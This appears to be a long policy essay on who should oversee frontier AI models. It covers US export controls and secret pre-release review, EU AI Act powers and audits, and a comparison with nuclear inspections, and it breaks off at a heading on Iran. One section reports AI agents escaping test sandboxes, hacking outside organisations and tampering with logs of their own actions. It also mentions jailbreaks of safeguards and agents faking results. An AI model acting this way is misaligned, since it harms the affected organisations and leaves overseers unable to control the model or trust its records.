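The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, usually sales to specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein adds that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

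The department gave few reasons for the restriction. After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the department had relied on a rule about military-intelligence users from a set of countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet had restricted foreigners from everywhere. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. The restriction also fitted the stated danger badly, because the letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, and if a jailbreak could turn Fable into a source of cyber weapons, it could do so for an American criminal.

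A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence, or appeal within 45 days to an under secretary in the same department. The requirement normally stays in force in the meantime. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law that courts usually use to review agency actions, so a company that sues has to argue that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

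One business, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. It argued that letting someone use a model over the internet does not release the technology behind it. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court no longer had an immediate reason to rule.

Legion had a good argument. When a customer of Anthropic gets an answer to a question, the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In 2016 the department said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law went that far.

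The department could respond that competitors can copy a model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard essay replies that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that the controlled "technology" could instead be the dangerous answer rather than the model. That fits the worry about hacking better, but the department's letter restricted the models and identified no specific answers.

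The department therefore had a sound basis for restricting who could handle the weights, but a doubtful one for cutting off ordinary customers. That doubt gave Anthropic little protection in practice, because a company must obey an order before contesting it. A few weeks without its best product may cost the company more than it could gain by winning in court a year later.

### Voluntary review or a licence

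*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October by the legal site Lawfare, argued that the government had begun running a "de facto AI model licensing system" without admitting it. Conner had already made the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Officials now determine what standard a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner concedes that no single step creates a licence. But OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 exactly two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, knowing what had happened to its competitor. When Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", Conner took the report as confirmation that companies now needed approval.

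Secrecy makes Conner's worry worse. A president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, and nobody outside would know. Conner does not allege that either has happened. But the suspicion of favouritism has some basis, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

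*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government does not approve private companies' releases. This claim has a serious legal basis, because a licensing law bars a company from selling a product until the government agrees, whereas the June order lets a company submit nothing and release its model anyway. The action against Anthropic looks more like a product recall, because it concerned one alleged fault and ended 18 days later, after the company had made commitments about security. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the action's speed, arguing that officials who fear a cyber weapon should cut off access first and settle the technical merits later. Conner also accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have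 done the same.

The comparison with a recall does not explain the case of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had not yet released, or why Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's future models. An executive planning the next launch knows that officials want to see the model first and can cut off every foreign customer overnight, so it would be reckless not to ask. Conner is right that companies are likely to seek permission, even though the law does not require it.

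This arrangement gives companies less protection than a licensing law would. A law could set a public standard, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal to someone outside the department. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly called the letter the compulsory clearance that Trump's order had disclaimed, "applied with even less process". The administration could not have lawfully created a licensing scheme by order alone because, as Just Security explained, it would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one.

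The framework also has a gap for open models. It lets developers submit closed models, which stay on the company's own computers, but expressly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A check before release matters most for open models, because the developer cannot recall them afterwards. Including them would have been hard, since many of the best come from Chinese companies with no reason to cooperate, but a law could at least cover American developers.

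### The testers in Washington and London

The Commerce Department has its own body for testing AI models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), without a dedicated act of Congress. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It cannot demand access to a model or stop a release. Its access depends on agreements with developers, and it signed the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

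The centre's budget is $10 million a year. At $400,000 per specialist, the figure used earlier for an Illinois audit, that would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computers. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since done both jobs. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

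In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would start answering to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might help, because test results would reach the people who make decisions, and the centre could gain money and prominence. OpenAI also wants the centre strengthened, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's plan would make it the government's main evaluator of frontier models.

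But the June order also has Kratsios and Cairncross advise the NSA on which models to cover. If the centre's staff discovered after a release that the government had missed a serious danger, they would have to report it to officials who had taken part in the original decision and who are also responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI. FAA engineers who objected to parts of Boeing's designs were in a similar position, and their managers overruled them.

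The UK AI Security Institute also dates from 2023 and has no power to compel developers either. Politico reported in April 2024 that several large companies had not yet given it the access to unreleased models that they had promised at a summit the previous November. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart.

The British institute publishes much of its work, including research papers and free software for other testers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that its staff found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. It also describes progress. Getting around one model's biological safeguards took about ten minutes, while doing the same for a model released six months later took more than seven hours. Most results are given without naming the models, so readers can learn how the field is changing but not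 which company to avoid. Withholding the names probably helps the institute keep its access.

British law doesn't guarantee that this will continue. The institute is part of a government department, and ministers could cut its budget or stop it publishing, just as officials in Washington can at CAISI. The British government also has less to lose by publishing, since most of the models belong to American companies. If Congress wanted similar openness from CAISI, it could require the centre to publish its methods and a summary of each assessment by a fixed date, with a classified annex for anything that would help an attacker.

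### Findings the government kept to itself

American officials were withholding inconvenient results before the centre went quiet. In October 2024, NIST helped run a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where testers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses. The testers found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as leaking personal data or producing misinformation. They also found parts of NIST's own guidance on AI risk too poorly defined to use.

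The report was finished while Biden was still president, but NIST never published it. WIRED revealed this in August 2025, citing people who said NIST had held back several AI documents, including this one, for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, staff suppressed a useful report without being ordered to, because they guessed that the next administration would dislike it. A legal duty to publish by a set date would have protected them, since they could have said they had no choice.

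The framework called for in the June order is also secret. The White House finished it by the start of August and said it would not release it. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reviewed a draft, and Cairncross's office then briefed them and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller companies and developers of open models feared the rules would entrench the largest firms. Neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners was public.

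Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September the government handed over 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The non-profit then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for companies joining a related cybersecurity scheme, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for it all.

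On 30 October the government withheld all the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the framework, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government claimed three exemptions for it, covering classified information, material that another statute keeps secret, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with the non-profit.

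Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry the agency most. Those risks are a good reason to classify the questions and scores, but they don't justify withholding who makes the decision, how long it may take, or which law allows it. The exemption for deliberations is also a poor fit for a finished policy, especially one whose draft officials had already shown to three companies.

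The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats companies the same. If officials cleared a favoured company's model despite a jailbreak as bad as Fable's, outsiders couldn't compare the two decisions.

### Who should have the power to stop a model

Days before the Commerce letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for a government power to block unsafe deployments, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In November he proposed legislation that went further, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training as well as releases. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

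David Sacks, who still advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by making compliance too expensive for small competitors. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* had already made this charge in June, predicting that Anthropic would offer its preferred licensing scheme as the sensible replacement for export controls.

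Anthropic could well gain from such a law, because it already employs people who write risk reports and a young competitor would have to hire such people. But the restrictions would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, and Anthropic had just lost the use of two. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers and keeping incumbents off the body that sets the standards. Sacks's objection also applies to the present arrangement, in which a few large companies can comment on secret rules hidden from their competitors. Companies find it harder to shape a public law in their favor, because their rivals can read it and object.

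Other critics worry more about delay than about who benefits. RANE's analysts thought the June restrictions could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited release, a modest delay, but a company that does not know when the government will decide may hold back investment as well as the model. A fixed deadline would reduce that uncertainty. Amodei's waiting period would cause a longer delay. Gould and Bostock forecast that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

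Blocking training would also rest on weaker evidence than blocking a release. Officials can test a finished model, but before training they would have to rely on forecasts, the previous model's behaviour, and the company's security. A company would find it hard to prove a judgement based on these wrong. To cover models that a company never releases, Congress could let officials restrict internal use once tests reveal a danger, but let them stop training only for reasons they can check, such as inadequate protection against theft.

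Any such law would also face a constitutional challenge. American courts are very reluctant to let the government forbid publication in advance, and they have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a licensing scheme should protect free speech however the courts decide that question. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the decision, courts could review it and perhaps Congress could override it. Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts at parts of this.

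A court reviewing a decision to block a model would want to know what the testers did and how sure they were. CAISSI would struggle to supply that evidence for several companies at once on $10 million a year. Its testers would also need enough independence to tell a judge that the government was wrong.

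## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Union's powers are set out in a published law, the AI Act of 2024, whereas American officials cut off a model by using an export rule written for other purposes and keep the terms of their review scheme secret. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, through a department called the AI Office. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

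Article 55 places the heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. They must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, so a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would fall under the European rules but not the Illinois ones.

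### From a request for documents to a fine

The Commission normally starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91 it can demand those that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly when the Act's scientific panel raises an alert. Commission staff can do the testing themselves or appoint independent experts.

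Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

These are formally requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one. It can also fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover:

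3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A start-up with €100 million in sales could face a fine of 15% of that amount. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million for any company.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so few fines are likely to reach the maximum. The developer sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

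Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted by The Next Web, pointed out that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". This makes it risky for a company to hide a bad result, because the fine for blocking the evaluation can be as large as the fine for the breach it conceals. But the Commission has to know what to ask for, because Articles 91 to 93 give it no power to search a company's offices unannounced, a power it has in competition cases.

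### Access on the Commission's terms

In July 2026, the Commission set out the details of its powers in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which lets it demand a model's weights, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be and make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. METR has no comparable right at Anthropic, where METR's staff work on the company's equipment.

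The Commission chooses the outside experts, usually from people who have answered a public call. It must consider whether an expert has shared owners, staff or resources with any AI developer, or had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert's independence but cannot veto the appointment. Few people both understand frontier models and have had no recent dealings with the companies that make them, so a strict reading of the rule could leave the Commission short of experts. The Commission would also have to decide whether METR's free tokens make METR less independent.

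The Commission's procedural regulation allows it to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This is the nearest European equivalent to the US Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, though the Commission has to identify an apparent breach of rules published in advance. A developer might challenge the power in court because it appears in the procedural regulation and not in the Act's articles on evaluations and measures.

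Articles 91 to 93 do not require the Commission to publish the results of its evaluations, and the regulation protects business secrets in the Commission's files. The public might therefore learn little about a model that the Commission examined and let pass.

### When a developer may skip outside evaluators

Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) notes that most leading Western developers signed the code but Meta did not. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

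The code asks developers of models with systemic risk to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them, in addition to their own tests. The outsiders need expertise in the risk they are testing for, the right technical skills and adequate security. A developer may do without them in two situations:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process.
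- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible in principle. Repeating every test for a minor update would waste the time of scarce evaluators, and a developer may not be able to find suitable ones. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies, and one that offered poor access or a tight deadline might get no suitable applicants. The code limits this by requiring the developer to explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluators, and how it chose any that it did use. The office can ask to see the call for evaluators and the replies, so a developer that ran a sham search would risk losing the office's trust.

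The developer still selects the evaluator, just as companies select the auditors of their accounts. The code also asks for tests of particular models rather than an audit of the company.

### The AI Office's staff

The office employs more than 140 people. Over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission says in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the work and that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the office's lead scientific adviser. People who work with AI developers can also report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, which may alert the office to documents it does not know exist.

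Forty people are enough to investigate narrow questions. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, so six reviews of that size would take one person between three and four years. But by the rough estimate used for Illinois, six full audits a year would occupy three-quarters of the safety unit, which has other duties. The Commission would have to choose its targets or rely heavily on outside experts.

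Expertise was of limited use while access to models was voluntary. The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June 2026. The Next Web reported in July that the office's outside evaluators had also had trouble getting access to some other frontier models. Since August, a developer that refuses access can be in breach of the law.

### AI agents that left their test environments

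The first test of these powers concerns events that became public just before the powers took effect. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during internal tests of their hacking ability. The models had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, and later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

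The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it had found three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

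OpenAI and Anthropic both published findings that embarrassed them, and Anthropic deliberately looked for its own. But outsiders had to rely on the companies to look for and publish such findings. After the OpenAI incident, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The code of practice gives developers up to five days after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it to the AI Office. OpenAI published its post two days after it noticed the activity, possibly before any report was due, though the longer delay was between the start of the activity and OpenAI noticing it.

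### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days on OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI asked the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data. The final version of the report is based on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers.

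The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They also found that the agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own actions.

The inquiry's scope excluded much of what a regulator would want to know: the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the report says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

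The investigators also had to give most of the reading to AI agents, because many of the records ran to millions of tokens. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had misled them. A second analysis with another developer's model would have been a useful check.

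The Commission could remove several of these limits, provided that the Act applies to the models in question.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The Commission under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates | Set by the Commission |
| The main model | No access | Can demand access, including the weights |
| Internal data | Whatever OpenAI supplied on request | Can demand the access that employees have |
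| Capacity to run models | OpenAI raised the limit tenfold when asked | Can set a minimum in advance |
| Confidential material | OpenAI could redact it from the report | Can read it, but must protect business secrets |

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and examine their training data, which is more than METR itself got. Wijk and colleagues admit that because they rely on invitations, they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from calling in outsiders. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by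 their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

### Requests for information, and no formal case yet

In October the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the new powers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Dublin that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU.

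The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the Commission's page *AI scientific panel*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had opened none as of 6 December. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

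The Commission has reason to hesitate before opening a case against OpenAI or Anthropic. After it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, so a finding against either company could be inconvenient for the Commission too. It could open a case without committing to a fine, but dropping the case later under a tariff threat would look worse than never opening one.

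### Whether the Act covers research

Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. OpenAI describes the main model in its incident as an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release. On the lawyers' reading, legislators chose to leave a company's tests of such a model in its own laboratory out of the Act, even if a test goes badly wrong.

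People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 supports this reading, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. But Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk that the Act already covers, so the Commission would have to connect the prototype to a model on the market, or show that the company's handling of risk was inadequate for its marketed models too.

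The Commission would have an easier case with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If the model was on sale in Europe by then, OpenAI could not easily describe the test as pre-release research. But Wijk and colleagues estimate that this model powered only about 5% of the agents involved. OpenAI could reply that the prototype caused the break-in and that the released product has safeguards that were switched off for the test.

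The second exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory. The agents did reach real companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic meant them to stay inside the laboratory, which weakens the argument that this was real-world testing.

A company could also argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before 2 August, when its power to fine developers began, even though their duties already applied in July. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after that date, such as leaving a known weakness in place, or against a misleading answer to its October questions.

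The research exemption has a good purpose, since a university laboratory should not need EU approval for an experiment. But it is poorly suited to an experiment that involves more than a thousand capable agents and harms another company. Legislators could keep the exemption and still require any developer of models with systemic risk to contain its research models and report escapes. Until they do, a court may have to decide how far the Commission can inspect a model that a company never sells.

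### Yearly audits of online platforms

The AI Act does not require developers to hire an auditor every year, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires this of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not sell the company related services in the 12 months before or after the audit. The company must change auditors after ten consecutive years. Of these limits, Illinois has only the one on fees.

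Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the first audits, which the audited companies published in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a smaller specialist. The first audits covered 19 services, and most of the overall opinions were negative.

The scoring rule explains much of that result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the auditors were independent of the clients paying them. An overall opinion is negative if the auditor finds a failure on even one obligation. Suppose a platform has 80 obligations and a 99% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting them all is 0.99^80, or about 45%, so a fairly careful company would still fail more often than not. The auditors' separate conclusions on each obligation are far more informative than the overall opinion.

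A company that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it will not. The audit report goes to the Commission, which can use it as evidence, but a negative opinion carries no automatic penalty. The Commission's early cases under the law, against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, all began before the first audits came out, so the negative opinions did not set them off, though they may have supplied evidence for some of them. The Commission's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, settled only part of an investigation opened two years earlier.

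The Commission had good reason not to open a case over every failed obligation, because some were minor and companies could correct them. But it does not have to say publicly which negative findings it will pursue and which it will leave to the company. If the EU extended yearly audits to AI developers, it could require the Commission to state publicly, within a fixed time, whether it will pursue each serious finding.

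## Nuclear inspections and the control of fissile material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Member governments fund the agency, which applies safeguards in about 190 countries. It cannot impose fines, unlike the European Commission, which can fine an AI developer that refuses access to a model.

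A country cannot replace the International Atomic Energy Agency with a more lenient inspector, but it may reject individual inspectors, and Iran barred several of the most experienced ones in 2023. The agency sends its detailed findings on a country to member governments in confidence, though journalists often obtain them. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto them.

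### How inspectors look for missing material

Each country declares its nuclear sites, their design, and how much uranium and plutonium they hold. Inspectors compare these declarations with each site's records, count and weigh what is there, and send samples to laboratories. They also wipe surfaces to collect particles, which can reveal undeclared work.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent them from doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty modelled partly on nuclear inspection, reports that the system has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras. When a seal is broken, inspectors measure the material again, because the break does not prove theft. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks they have to expect,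 such as replacing stolen fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

The central check is the material balance, which works like a stock check in a warehouse:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 590 kg left at the end. It should have 600 kg, so 10 kg is missing. That is more than a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs.

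If the plant stored plutonium in sealed cans, 10 kg missing would be alarming, because inspectors can count cans and the balance should be exactly zero. But a reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and some always clings to pipes or ends up in waste. The agency expects a measurement error of about 1% at such a plant:

1% × 8,000 kg = 80 kg = 10 × 8 kg

The error equals ten significant quantities, so inspectors can learn almost nothing from a 10 kg gap. The 1% is a standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, a plant with no theft would show a gap of more than 80 kg, in either direction, about one year in three. Inspectors willing to raise a false alarm one year in 20 would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kg. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft from the annual balance only if it reached about 260 kg, or 33 significant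 quantities.

Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to produce eight tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* recounts that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the International Atomic Energy Agency could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants.

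More frequent balances help, because about 667 kg would pass through such a plant in a month, and 1% of that is under 7 kg. But someone who took 2 kg a month would stay within each month's error and have 24 kg by the end of the year. CNIC's *Data*, from a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, makes the same point about small gaps that add up over several years. It also reports the Japanese government's reply that seals and surveillance back up the balance, which is fair as long as the inspectors know every route by which plutonium could leave.

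*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) explains that inspectors at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant could not check every design feature, so they verified the most important ones completely and sampled the rest. They helped to calibrate just under 100 of the plant's several hundred tanks. In the tank where the dissolved fuel is first measured, they found that metal sheaths were trapping air and distorting the readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost. The IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator shared the cost of developing the safeguards. The operator's share is less worrying than Enron's fees to Arthur Andersen because the operator, unlike Enron, could not dismiss its inspectors.

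### Few routes to a bomb

Inspectors can concentrate on a small number of plants because a bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and raising that share takes specialised equipment, usually thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor, and extracting it takes a reprocessing plant.

Countries that sell this equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Its members, now 48 governments, agree on lists of items to restrict, but each enforces the lists under its own laws. The controls slow countries down but don't close every route. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iraq chose a cruder method, based on giant magnets, that the United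 States had abandoned after the Second World War, and bought many of the parts as ordinary industrial goods. In 1992 the suppliers added a second list for equipment with both nuclear and other uses.

### Iraq: the wrong buildings

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre and reported, correctly, that the fuel Iraq had declared was all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The agency checked whether declarations were accurate but had few ways to find out whether they were complete.

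Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council ordered it to let them go anywhere. In June 1991 they photographed lorries taking the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. They then supervised the destruction of the equipment. Both the discovery and the destruction depended on Iraq's defeat, so the case is weak evidence of what inspectors can achieve in a country that has not lost a war.

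The agency responded to its failure with a review, begun in 1993, that led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that adopt a protocol based on it declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought one into force. But accepting one is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

Inspectors in Iraq also made a finding that was inconvenient for the United States. In March 2003 the agency's head told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later, and their own search teams eventually reached the same conclusion.

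### North Korea: a correct finding and no penalty

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. Samples taken by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated that it had done so at least three times, and the plutonium did not match the waste it was supposed to have come from. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which allows access to places a country has not declared.

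North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which had the power to impose sanctions but only called on it to cooperate. China, which held a veto, opposed going further. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two promised reactors. The deal put off the disputed inspection. Inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

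*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) counts North Korea among the International Atomic Energy Agency's successes, saying that the discrepancies in its declaration led to its withdrawal and to international sanctions. The detection was a success, because chemists caught a false declaration from a few samples. But the UN sanctions came 13 years later, after North Korea had the bomb. The finding also helped bring about a freeze that kept the plutonium plant idle for eight years.

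### Iran: a finding, two wars and a missing stockpile

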